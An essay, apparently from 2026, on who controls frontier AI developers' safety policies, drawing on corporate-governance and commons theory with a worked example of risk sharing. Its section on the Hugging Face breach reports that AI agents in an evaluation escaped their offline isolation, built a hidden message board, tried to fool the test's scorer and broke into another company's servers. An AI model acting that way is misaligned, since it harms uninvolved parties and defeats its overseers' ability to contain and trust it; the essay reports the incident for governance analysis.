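# Stakeholder voice and control over AI developers' internal governance rules

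## Who sets an AI developer's safety rules and who bears the costs

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most frontier developers publish a safety policy, a set of written rules on which dangers the company tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides on training and release. The policy is part of the company's internal governance rules, which also include the charter, committees and procedures used to apply and change the policy.

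An AI developer writes its own safety rules, interprets them and can amend them. When the rules fail, much of the loss falls on users, other firms, governments and sometimes people who have never heard of the model. Outsiders can push back through means such as shareholder votes, purchasing decisions, public consultations, outside testing, legislation and lawsuits. These vary widely in how much power they give outsiders over the rules themselves, and that power is easy to overestimate.

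### What a safety policy contains

The fullest comparison of AI developers' safety policies is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR dates the first policy to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

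Most of the twelve policies work similarly. The company names a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability, usually before release and often during training too. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must tighten security around the model's weights (the trained numbers, which a thief could copy and run) and limit what the released model will do. If these safeguards are not ready, many of the companies promise to hold back the release, and some promise to stop development. The policy also names the people who decide and describes how the company may revise it.

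Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level, and had paused the work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements. A threshold can therefore restrict OpenAI's work, but insiders judge when it does. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or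 rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes new safety reviews at each stage from training to release, involving the same advisory group and board committee.

METR made its count for these twelve companies twice in 2025, and the two editions differ a little.

| Element | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
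|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

All twelve companies had provided for changing their policy. Four (Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) had no condition under which they would halt development. METR's table shows only whether an element is present, so a weak version counts the same as a strong one. For example, METR counted stated intentions to set up oversight as "accountability", though such oversight would not necessarily give any outsider the power to stop anything.

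The number twelve also depends on what is counted. In the March edition, METR noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, which would make at least fourteen. One company may also now have several documents. California now legally requires large developers to publish one, and OpenAI wrote a second, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

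### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a company of about 200 people that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) must find and exploit weaknesses in programs. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but the agents got around both restrictions and turned an internal file service into a message board. An OpenAI team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the file service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents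 had a new message board, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an internal alert followed on 19 July, evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible emerged on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted this on 21 July.

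METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to figures from OpenAI's technical report that Axios relayed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, as IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

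The most damaging findings concern OpenAI's own rules and how it applied them. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended the safeguards of its public products to this evaluation. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them here. OpenAI estimated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the gap by saying the company had underestimated the model.

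Hugging Face had no part in these decisions, yet it had to close the flaws the agents had used, rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. Rules set by others affected it again when its staff submitted the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model it could run on its own machines (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

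OpenAI also bore some of the burden. It paused some training, moved staff to security work and added monitoring that, on Constantin's figures, increases the computing a run needs by about 20%. But OpenAI chose those measures and wrote the new rules that came with them, including an expectation that staff pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Hugging Face could only make requests. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the complete records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for research on defences. When Jacobs wrote *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither. Delangue told CNN that his company had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest developers, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Hugging Face потребовала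 от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Others did sue, including a public-interest law non-profit in September and the state of California in November. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

Whether the fault was a configuration error or an underestimated model, OpenAI alone decided how to isolate the agents, whether to monitor them and when to restart. How much of this was new is debatable. Delangue saw an unprecedented kind of attack, while some researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. Hugging Face had security flaws of its own, and Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during testing.

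### Who has a stake, and what each group gets

A cost-bearer is anyone who suffers a loss or faces a risk because of a developer's decisions, whether or not they deal with the developer. Founders, investors and Hugging Face are all cost-bearers under this definition. They differ in what they receive in exchange and in whether they agreed to the exchange.

Founders risk their reputation, the value of their shares and sometimes a lawsuit in their own name. Florida, for example, sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In return, founders get authority over the company, and great wealth if it succeeds. Investors can lose money from caution as well as from failure, since delays, extra monitoring and court penalties all reduce the value of what they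 own. They accepted that risk for a share of the gains. Employees stake their careers, and often part of their savings, on one firm. They receive pay, and they also learn early what is going wrong, which hardly any outsiders do.

Users get a useful service, often free, but some may be seriously harmed by it. At least eight US states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, fed paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has replied that it built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it. Business customers get abilities they can build into their own work, but they depend on rules that the supplier can tighten or loosen. Hugging Face's blocked forensic work is a small example of that drawback.

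Third parties have made no bargain with the developer. In January 2026, California sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop the creation of sexual images of people who had not consented to them (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The people in such images may never have used xAI's product. Hugging Face is a less clear case because its business depends on the growth of AI, but it gained nothing from the ExploitGym run itself.

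Governments collect taxes from AI developers, but they also pay for investigations and emergency response when AI systems cause harm. Their own systems can be targets too. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into Australian government websites. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that the state drew $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A state in that position has reasons both to restrain the company and to be lenient with it.

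The public bears the catastrophic risks that safety policies exist to prevent, and it receives the general benefits of the technology. Altman and Pachocki have argued that spreading AI widely is itself a protection, because society then learns to withstand it. They compare this with cars, which better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made safer without stopping anyone from driving. The comparison is fair as a point about resilience, but pedestrians can vote for the legislatures that pass traffic laws, while nobody outside an AI company votes on its safety policy.

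### The five powers and effective power

"Having a say" can mean anything from reading a document to overruling its author, so it helps to separate five powers. A block of flats run by a management company gives an example of each.

- The power to know a rule: a resident can read the house rules in the lobby.
- The power to be heard on it: she can speak at a meeting before the manager sets next year's charges.
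- The power to block a decision: the manager cannot knock through her wall unless she signs.
- The power to amend the rule: the owners can vote to lift the ban on pets.
- The power to enforce it: she can go to court to make the manager repair the lift, as the contract requires.

Effective power is the ability to cause, block or reverse a change to a rule without the developer's consent. Suppose a building manager bans bicycles from the hallway, residents complain, and he gives way. The residents had influence, but he could have kept the ban. If the owners can vote the ban down over his objection, they have effective power. The standard is strict because a company can later withdraw what it conceded voluntarily. It therefore leaves out embarrassment and persuasion, although both plainly move companies. OpenAI, for example, changed a good deal after July 2026 while the press and several attorneys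 general were watching.

Knowing a rule and being heard on it therefore do not give stakeholders effective power, though little else works without knowledge. Before the breach, Hugging Face could read OpenAI's published framework but had no way to learn that the monitors were off. The same problem continued afterwards. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. Even in the outside investigation, OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Enforcement has a different weakness, because it holds a company to the rule as written, and the company can often rewrite the rule if it dislikes the result.

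### Rules on capabilities, behaviour and uses

Developers keep at least three kinds of rules, and outsiders' influence differs for each. Rules on dangerous capabilities are the core of the safety policy. Rules on model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, set out how a model should answer and what it should refuse. Rules on permitted uses tell customers what they may do with the product. A company can move a risk from one kind of rule to another. When METR compared policies in March 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion among its risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* then left persuasion to the Model Spec and to limits on political use, and by December it was no longer on the framework's list.

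Such a move changes who can notice a failure. Anyone with an account can see how a model behaves, and can complain or leave. A large customer can bargain over permitted uses, and misuse often leaves visible evidence. California's attorney general sent his letter to xAI within days of opening an investigation, because the images were already circulating. But companies test for dangerous capabilities internally, on models they may never release, and the details can be too hazardous to publish. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so no customer could have refused to buy it.

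## Theories of bearing risk without holding control

Economists and lawyers have long studied people who bear the risks of an enterprise that someone else runs, usually shareholders. They have also studied contracts with gaps, businesses that farmers or workers own together, and villages that share a fishery. Four theories from this work help describe the position of people who bear the risks an AI developer creates, though each applies only in part, for a different reason.

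### Owners who do not control

The oldest of the four theories comes from *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932), which described how companies with tens of thousands of shareholders were replacing businesses run by their owners. An investor in such a company gives up control over how his wealth is used and may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

In the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, Berle and Means separate three relations a person can have to an enterprise: having an interest in it, so that he gains or loses by what happens to it; having power over it; and acting for it, as a hired manager does. A farmer who works his own land has all three relations to his farm. A nineteenth-century factory owner had the interest and the power, and paid managers to act. In the large corporation, the shareholders keep the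 interest, while the power passes to a small group they call "the control".

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, measured how far control had separated from ownership among the 200 largest American companies outside finance. He defined control as the actual power to choose most of the board of directors. On that definition, managers controlled 44% of the companies at the end of 1929, and those companies held 58% of the group's wealth. People who owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies. Means admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses, but some cases were clear. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of its stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. A small shareholder could skip the annual election, cast a vote too small to matter, or sign the vote over to a committee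 that the managers had appointed, so the managers could more or less choose their own successors.

Historians have since questioned how general the separation of ownership and control was. Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed their work in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* They accepted that ownership of American public companies varies, but still thought the separation was a suitable starting point.

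Berle and Means illustrate why the separation matters with an example. The people in control own 60% of a company and make $1 million by selling it a property. If the company loses the same amount, they bear $600,000 of the loss through their shares and are still $400,000 ahead, at the other shareholders' expense. The smaller the controllers' stake, the more they gain from such a deal. More generally, someone who bears only part of a loss will accept losses that the whole group would refuse.

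OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately separated control from financial stake, rather than control slipping away from many small shareholders. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes how both companies gave much of the control to outsiders with no financial stake, who were supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. Means knew of similar arrangements, although mostly for less public-spirited ends. In a voting trust, for example, trustees cast the votes and investors kept only a claim on the profits.

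A gap between owners and managers can benefit bystanders. Berle and Means argue that managers are in conflict with owners when, out of professional pride, they treat workers better than competition requires. A chief executive who holds back a profitable model to protect bystanders is in the same kind of conflict with shareholders. Shareholders with more control might stop him, but when they lack that control, the bystanders' protection depends on what he happens to care about.

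### What a shareholder has and the public lacks

Shareholders and the public both bear losses from decisions they do not make, but they differ in what they can do about it.

A shareholder who dislikes how a company is run can sell her shares, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, as opposed to voice, but a member of the public who dislikes how a developer tests its AI agents cannot avoid the risk they pose. The shareholder can also spread her savings over a hundred companies, so she loses little if one fails. The public has no similar way to spread the risk of a catastrophe, which could harm a person's health, job and savings at the same time.

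Shareholders can occasionally vote out the people who control a company. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, sought to remove its chairman, who refused to resign. Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders, hired eminent lawyers and won with 59% of all the votes outstanding. Means points out that few shareholders could afford such a fight, while the people already in control can charge their side of it to the company. Critics of an AI developer who own no shares are in a worse position because they have no election to contest.

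The law also gives shareholders some protection. By the 1930s American courts required managers to attend to the business, to be loyal to the corporation and to use reasonable prudence, and a minority shareholder could make the corporation recover its losses. This protection had gaps. For example, if a director learned that the company had struck oil and bought shares from someone who had not heard, most courts let him keep the profit, because he owed his duty to the corporation and had not harmed it. Later securities law largely closed that gap. Berle and Means concluded that legal duties were the only safeguard a shareholder could enforce, and that without them a share would be worth only what "the good nature or the good faith or the economic advantage" of those in charge made it worth. A reader of a voluntary safety policy is in roughly that position. Members of the public can sometimes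 sue over a harm, but they have no general right to make managers run the company prudently.

Dividends and a rising share price compensate shareholders for the risk they bear, but members of the public who are more exposed to AI's risks do not receive a larger share of its benefits in return.

These differences undermine a familiar answer to Berle and Means. *From Pluralism to Individualism* (Tsuk, 2005) recounts how American corporate lawyers came to regard the separation of ownership and control as mostly harmless. They argued that investors preferred to stay passive because they could diversify, that managers wanted profits too, and that the market for shares kept managers in check. Each argument relies on something that bystanders lack.

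Tsuk also shows that the book's original conclusion was about society at large. Berle and Means rejected both running companies for the shareholders alone and leaving managers free to do as they liked. They argued that shareholders, having surrendered control and responsibility, had also surrendered the right to be the only beneficiaries, so the community could demand that corporations serve everyone. Managers would still decide what serving everyone meant, and Berle and Means hoped they might become "a purely neutral technocracy" that balanced the claims of different groups. An AI developer could meet that standard without giving outsiders any effective power over its rules.

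### The right to decide what a contract leaves open

No safety policy can settle every question in advance. In the ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI's staff had to decide for themselves what to monitor and whether to continue after an alert. Economists use the term "residual control right" for the right to decide whatever contracts and laws leave open.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define owning an asset as holding all the rights over it that a contract doesn't assign to someone else. Some rights are always left over because listing every one would cost too much. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the book sells better than expected and the contract has no provision for a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

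Their model has two firms and two dates. At the first date the manager of each firm i makes an investment aᵢ, such as the effort of setting up a well-functioning business, which a court could not verify. At the second date, somebody chooses how to use each firm's assets (q₁ and q₂). Manager i then receives a benefit

Bᵢ[aᵢ, φᵢ(q₁, q₂)],

where φᵢ stands for the way both firms' choices affect him. The managers cannot write a contract about q₁ and q₂ beforehand, because the possibilities are too many and too complicated. All they can settle is who will own which assets, and so who will choose. Once the second date arrives, both can see the situation and renegotiate at no cost. They therefore always end up using the assets in the best way, whoever owns them. Ownership affects how they divide the gains.

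How gains will be divided matters because people anticipate it when deciding whether to invest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publisher could spend $60,000 developing a series that would bring in $100,000, but only if a particular printer agrees to run extra copies. If the printer owns the press, he can hold out for half of the $100,000. The publisher would then lose $10,000, so she doesn't develop the series. If she owned the press, she would go ahead, but the printer would have less reason to run it well. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another only when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the seller's management.

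Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended this reasoning from two managers to any number of assets and people, including employees. They treat an owner's power as the ability to keep others from using the asset. Their model favours giving an asset to a person without whom it is useless. It also gives a reason not to give several people a veto over the same asset, since each can then hold up the others.

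The idea of residual control applies well to AI developers. Most of what matters in a safety policy depends on judgement, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether a safeguard is sufficient. Whoever makes those judgements has more power than the text of the policy suggests. Grossman and Hart note that an owner keeps all rights to use an asset except those the owner has given away or the government or someone else has taken by force. A developer can therefore lose specific rights through a new law or a binding contract, but it keeps any rights they don't mention.

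However, the theory is a poor guide to who should control an AI developer. It gives control to the party to a contract whose investment would suffer most without it. Hugging Face had invested nothing in ExploitGym, so on this reasoning it would have no claim to a say in the test. The theory also assumes costless renegotiation between equally informed parties, but Hugging Face did not know there was anything to negotiate.

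Grossman and Hart also point out that an owner cannot bind himself to intervene only when it would help, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody managed to specify. An outside body with residual control over a developer might promise to act only against catastrophic risks, but it could not write that promise precisely enough for anyone to enforce. A specific right, such as a right to block the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a certain test, avoids this problem but leaves the developer to decide everything the test does not measure.

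### Which group should own the firm

Henry Hansmann, a law professor and economist, gave outsiders' interests a larger place in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). He uses "patrons" for everyone who deals with a firm, including its lenders, workers, suppliers and customers. Any class of patrons could own the firm, which means having the right to control it and receive its profits. Investors own most large manufacturers, but farmers own many dairies and lawyers own law firms.

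Whichever class owns the firm, the other classes have to protect themselves by contract. Contracts protect them poorly when they are locked in or cannot judge what they are buying. Ownership has costs too, because the owners must supervise the managers, bear the risk of the business and agree with each other. Hansmann adds the costs of contracting for every class that does not own the firm to the costs of ownership for the class that does. The arrangement with the lowest total is efficient, and he expects competition to favour it.

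He gives particular weight to how hard it is for a group to agree. Partners in a law firm do similar work and want similar things, so they can govern themselves fairly easily. Pilots, mechanics and clerks in one airline would disagree about wages, investment and much else. Disagreement takes time and leads to bad decisions, because each vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to lose. To illustrate a common pattern, suppose 60 people would each gain $1 from an early release and 40 would each lose $10. The release would win the vote by 60 to 40, although the group as a whole would lose $340.

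AI developers serve people with very different interests. Some users want a model that refuses less, while others want stricter limits for their children. Security researchers want help with attacks that hospitals would rather nobody could carry out. Investors are easier to satisfy as a group because most want the company to be worth more. Hansmann's theory therefore gives a good reason, without assuming misconduct, why investors, or founders and investors together, so often end up with control.

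Hansmann's sum, however, counts only costs to patrons, the people who deal with the firm. It leaves out third parties, such as the people in the sexual images that led California to act against xAI. An arrangement could therefore have the lowest total cost for a developer's patrons and still expose everyone else to serious danger. Third parties have no contract with the developer to improve, so they have to rely on laws and courts.

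Hansmann did explain why some firms have no owners. Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad cannot see whether the food arrives, and would worry that an owner might keep the money. Such donors are also too scattered to run the organisation themselves. A non-profit addresses this worry by barring its managers from taking the profits. Safety is similarly hard to observe from outside, which is one argument for putting a developer under a non-profit's control. But a ban on taking profits does not ensure that managers know what is safe or resist pressure from their funders.

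### Users of a resource and makers of its rules

Ownership can be divided into several rights, and someone may hold some of them without the others. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom identified five in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), mainly with fisheries in mind. The list below applies these rights to a frontier model.

| Right | In a fishery | With a frontier model | Who usually holds it |
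|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the fishing ground | Using the model | Customers, on the developer's terms |
| Withdrawal | Taking fish | Taking outputs and building on them | Customers, on the developer's terms |
| Management | Setting rules for nets and seasons | Writing the safety policy and retraining the model | The developer |
| Exclusion | Deciding who may fish | Deciding who gets an account or restricted tools | The developer |
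| Alienation | Selling or leasing the rights to manage and exclude | Selling the company or licensing the model to others | The developer and its owners |

Schlager and Ostrom put access and withdrawal on one level, and management, exclusion and alienation on a higher one. People with only lower-level rights use the resource under rules that others have made, while those with higher-level rights help make future rules. Schlager and Ostrom use the term "authorised user" for someone who may enter a fishery and take fish but has no part in making the rules. A customer of an AI developer is an authorised user in this sense, however much it pays, while a bystander has none of the five rights.

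Ostrom argued in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often manage it well for generations without selling it off or handing it to the state. She compared irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures, and identified eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the third principle as the requirement that most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. Democratic theorists defend a similar idea as the all-affected principle, but Ostrom's version is an observation about which institutions last. Participation helps them last because people who fish a bay every day notice when a rule no longer suits it, and they are more willing to obey rules they helped to write.

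Garrido-Merchán thinks the third principle most sharply separates a commons from a firm, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which takes its rules from statute. He applies the principles to five layers of AI: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. His examples include data cooperatives, publicly funded supercomputers and BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model. These examples show that people can build parts of AI under shared rules, but not that a company with its own model weights would accept such rules. Garrido-Merchán also counts access to computing power among the obstacles.

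The fishery comparison also has a problem with boundaries. Ostrom's first principle is that everyone knows who belongs to the group and what it shares. Fishers who break a rule and those who suffer from it are largely the same people, so each has a reason to accept limits. But a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, most of whom have never used it. A group of everyone affected would have no clear limit, while a group of users alone would leave out many of those with most to lose. Ostrom's eighth principle, organising large systems in layers, helps somewhat, because local groups could settle local questions and send delegates to help decide the rest. But she derived it from communities that already governed themselves, and the people whom AI developers put at risk have no such groups to build on.

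Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, combines Ostrom's principles with a theory of the firm to ask how a company can keep its human staff and AI agents working towards its goals. That would matter to an organisation that runs many agents, but it does not help outsiders who object to the company's goals.

### A worked example

The four theories share a difficulty that simple arithmetic makes clearer. All the numbers below are invented.

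A developer is about to release a model. Delaying the release for more testing would cost it C = $200 million. The delay would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.5 percentage points, and the disaster would cause $100 billion of harm. The expected benefit of the delay is therefore

0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million.

The delay is worth $300 million more than it costs, so a single person who bore all the costs and all the harm would choose it. The developer, however, bears only a share s of the harm, through damages, lost customers or a lower share price. It keeps the delay only if

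s × $500 million ≥ $200 million,

that is, if s is at least 0.4. A developer that bears 10% of the harm saves itself $50 million in expected losses by waiting and gives up $200 million to do so. It releases the model. Nobody there needs to be reckless, and the staff may know the odds exactly. Berle and Means's controllers sold their property to the company on the same calculation, with a 60% share of the loss.

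The condition has another form that is more useful for thinking about law. The developer keeps the delay if the loss it would itself suffer in a disaster is at least

C ÷ 0.005 = $40 billion.

If a company worth $10 billion causes a disaster that does more damage than that, a court can take at most the $10 billion. If a precaution would lower the chance of the disaster by 0.5 percentage points, the most the company would rationally spend on it is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million. That figure would be the same if the disaster were ten times worse, because the company could still lose only $10 billion.

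Giving the decision to outsiders does not automatically produce a better result. Suppose a longer delay would bring the same $500 million benefit but cost the developer $2 billion, a net loss of $1.5 billion. Outsiders who pay none of that cost would still want the delay because it reduces their risk, and they would want it just as much if it cost the developer $20 billion.

Both errors arise because the decider's share of the delay's cost differs from their share of the harm. Let t be the first share and s the second. The decider chooses the delay if s × benefit ≥ t × cost, which gives the right answer in every case only if s and t are equal and above zero. The developer in the example has t = 1 and a small s, while the outsiders have a large s and t = 0. Someone who bore 1% of each would decide correctly. Shareholders are reasonable judges of risks that stay inside the company for the same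 reason, since a person with 1% of the shares bears about 1% of what the company spends and 1% of what it loses.

Actual outsiders would bear part of the burden. Customers would wait longer for a useful product, and delaying a medical tool could lead to deaths. Outsiders' t is therefore above zero, but it varies from group to group and would be almost zero for a third party with no use for the product.

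The largest simplification is that everybody agrees on the 0.5 points, which nobody can measure with any confidence in practice. If the developer believes that the delay would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, it would expect a benefit of $100 million and refuse the $200 million delay even with s = 1. If the true figure is 2.5 points, the benefit is $2.5 billion and the outsiders were right to ask for the $2 billion delay. A dispute over who should decide is therefore partly about whose estimate to use.

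### Making the developer pay, moving the decision, bargaining

The condition s × $500 million ≥ $200 million suggests three ways to get the first delay accepted.

One option is to raise s by making the developer pay for more of the harm, through liability, fines or compulsory insurance. The developer still makes the decision using its own knowledge, but now has a reason to take other people's losses into account. It would also still refuse the wasteful $2 billion delay. This approach is constrained by the $40 billion limit in the example and by the difficulty of proving who caused what. After the worst disasters, there may be no working court to collect the money. A higher s also does not help when the developer has misjudged the danger, because a company that sees little risk will not spend much to avoid it, whatever the penalty. By Pachocki's account, OpenAI saw little risk before the Hugging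 Face breach.

Another remedy is to move the decision to someone whose shares of the cost and the harm are closer to equal. Moving it completely would require a new owner. More modest versions give an outside body the right to block certain releases, or require its consent before the developer weakens a rule. Of the three remedies, only this one directly gives effective power to cost-bearers or their representatives. How well it works depends on how informed and independent the new decision-maker is, and Weiss doubts both. Investors, large technology partners and founders control the money, computing power and knowledge that a young company needs, so an outsider with formal control and good motives may still give way if the company would otherwise fail.

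The remaining way is to bargain. The developer with s = 0.1 would lose $150 million by accepting the $200 million delay, after counting the $50 million it saves itself, while the outsiders would gain $450 million. If they paid the developer any amount between those two figures, both sides would be better off. If outsiders instead had the right to insist on the $2 billion delay, it would be worth $450 million to them and would cost the developer $1.95 billion, so the developer could pay them to drop the demand. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach an efficient result whoever holds the right at the start. Grossman and Hart rely on the same reasoning once their two managers reach the second date.

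Such a deal is plausible between two parties but not with 300 million outsiders. The $450 million benefit is $1.50 per person, and the total gain from a deal ($450 million less $150 million) is only $1 per person. Finding people, explaining the risk and collecting their money would cost more than $1 each. Each person would also do better by letting the others pay, since the delay would protect her anyway and her $1.50 would not determine whether it happened.

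Giving each of them a veto reverses the problem, because the developer must then buy everyone's consent. It can afford at most $1.95 billion, or $6.50 per person, to avoid the $2 billion delay. If one person in a thousand holds out for $10,000, those 300,000 people alone ask for $3 billion and the deal fails. Some of the people at risk cannot bargain at all, because they are children or not yet born, or because nobody knows who the victims will be. Even Hugging Face, a single organisation with a capable chief executive, had no reason before July 2026 to think it should bargain with OpenAI about message boards, and afterwards it had little to offer in exchange for what it asked.

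Bargaining could also reward threats. A developer that received $150 million to delay one release would have a reason to propose another dangerous one.

### The case for leaving control with developers

Developers and their defenders can use these theories to make a strong argument against giving control to outsiders. The people who trained a model know most about it. They have seen the failed experiments and know which test results are artefacts, and much of this knowledge has never been written down. Weiss separates two causes of unsafe conduct by insiders: a conflict of interest, because safety costs them money, and a lack of competence, because they fail to see the danger or choose the wrong response. Replacing insiders with disinterested outsiders reduces the conflict but may make the competence problem worse. A board of well-meaning outsiders could spend months on a danger that the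 engineers know to be minor and miss a more serious one.

Some decisions are also too urgent for an assembly of stakeholders, which could not meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's new rules allow for checking a severe alert. Decisions that allow more time would still run into Hansmann's costs of collective decision, because the people affected disagree about refusals, privacy, price and how much risk to take. A vote among them could produce rules that nobody would have chosen, or let a mildly inconvenienced majority outvote a minority in serious danger.

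Control also gives people a reason to invest. By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, a team that expects outsiders to overrule it will put less effort into work that no contract can specify, such as careful safety research. Weiss adds that unusual structures may deter the investors and staff that responsible development needs. Outsiders may also ask for too much delay, since they bear little of its cost. While one developer waits, a less careful rival may release a similar model. If four-fifths of the risk in the worked example would therefore remain despite the delay, the delay is worth only $100 million, less than its $200 million cost.

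The argument from expertise is strongest on technical questions and much weaker on how to weigh other people's losses. An engineer may know better than anyone that a model has a 0.5-point higher chance of causing a disaster, but she cannot work out from that how much of the risk strangers should carry so that her company can release on time. Insiders' competence is also limited. OpenAI's staff, for example, resumed the ExploitGym tests despite earlier warnings. An outsider with access to the same records might have decided no better, but would at least have had no schedule to meet.

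The need for speed is a reason to let insiders stop a dangerous run immediately. Decisions about when to restart it, or whether to weaken the policy that required the stop, can usually wait, so speed is a poor reason to leave them to insiders alone. The rules could let any senior engineer halt a run but require outside consent to resume the most dangerous ones. False alarms would then cause some delay, and the developer could reasonably want a deadline for the outsiders' decision.

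Hansmann's objection counts against asking everyone to vote on everything, but it has less force against a small body with one narrow question, such as whether to release a model that has crossed a named threshold. People who disagree about how often a chatbot should refuse may still agree that it should not help anyone make a biological weapon. The narrow question removes only part of the problem, because they would still disagree about how many months of delay are justified to prevent this. Shareholders with different interests already delegate to a board, and Means found that most of them hardly governed their companies themselves.

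A narrow right to block also partly addresses the worry about investment, because the developer would keep residual control and the profits from its work, and could plan around losing one specific power. Rivals are a harder problem, because a block at one company doesn't constrain the others. That favours binding rules for all frontier developers over changes to a single company's charter.

The remaining danger is that delegates become a second group in control who do not bear the consequences. They will block too much if they answer for disasters but never for needless delay, and they may block nothing if the developer chooses them, pays them and controls what they see. Requiring them to publish their reasons, including an estimate of the harm each delay causes and who bears it, would at least let others check their work. It would not make the delegates' own losses proportional to the harm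 they cause, and none of the four theories offers an arrangement that does so when the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company.

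## How developers change their own safety policies

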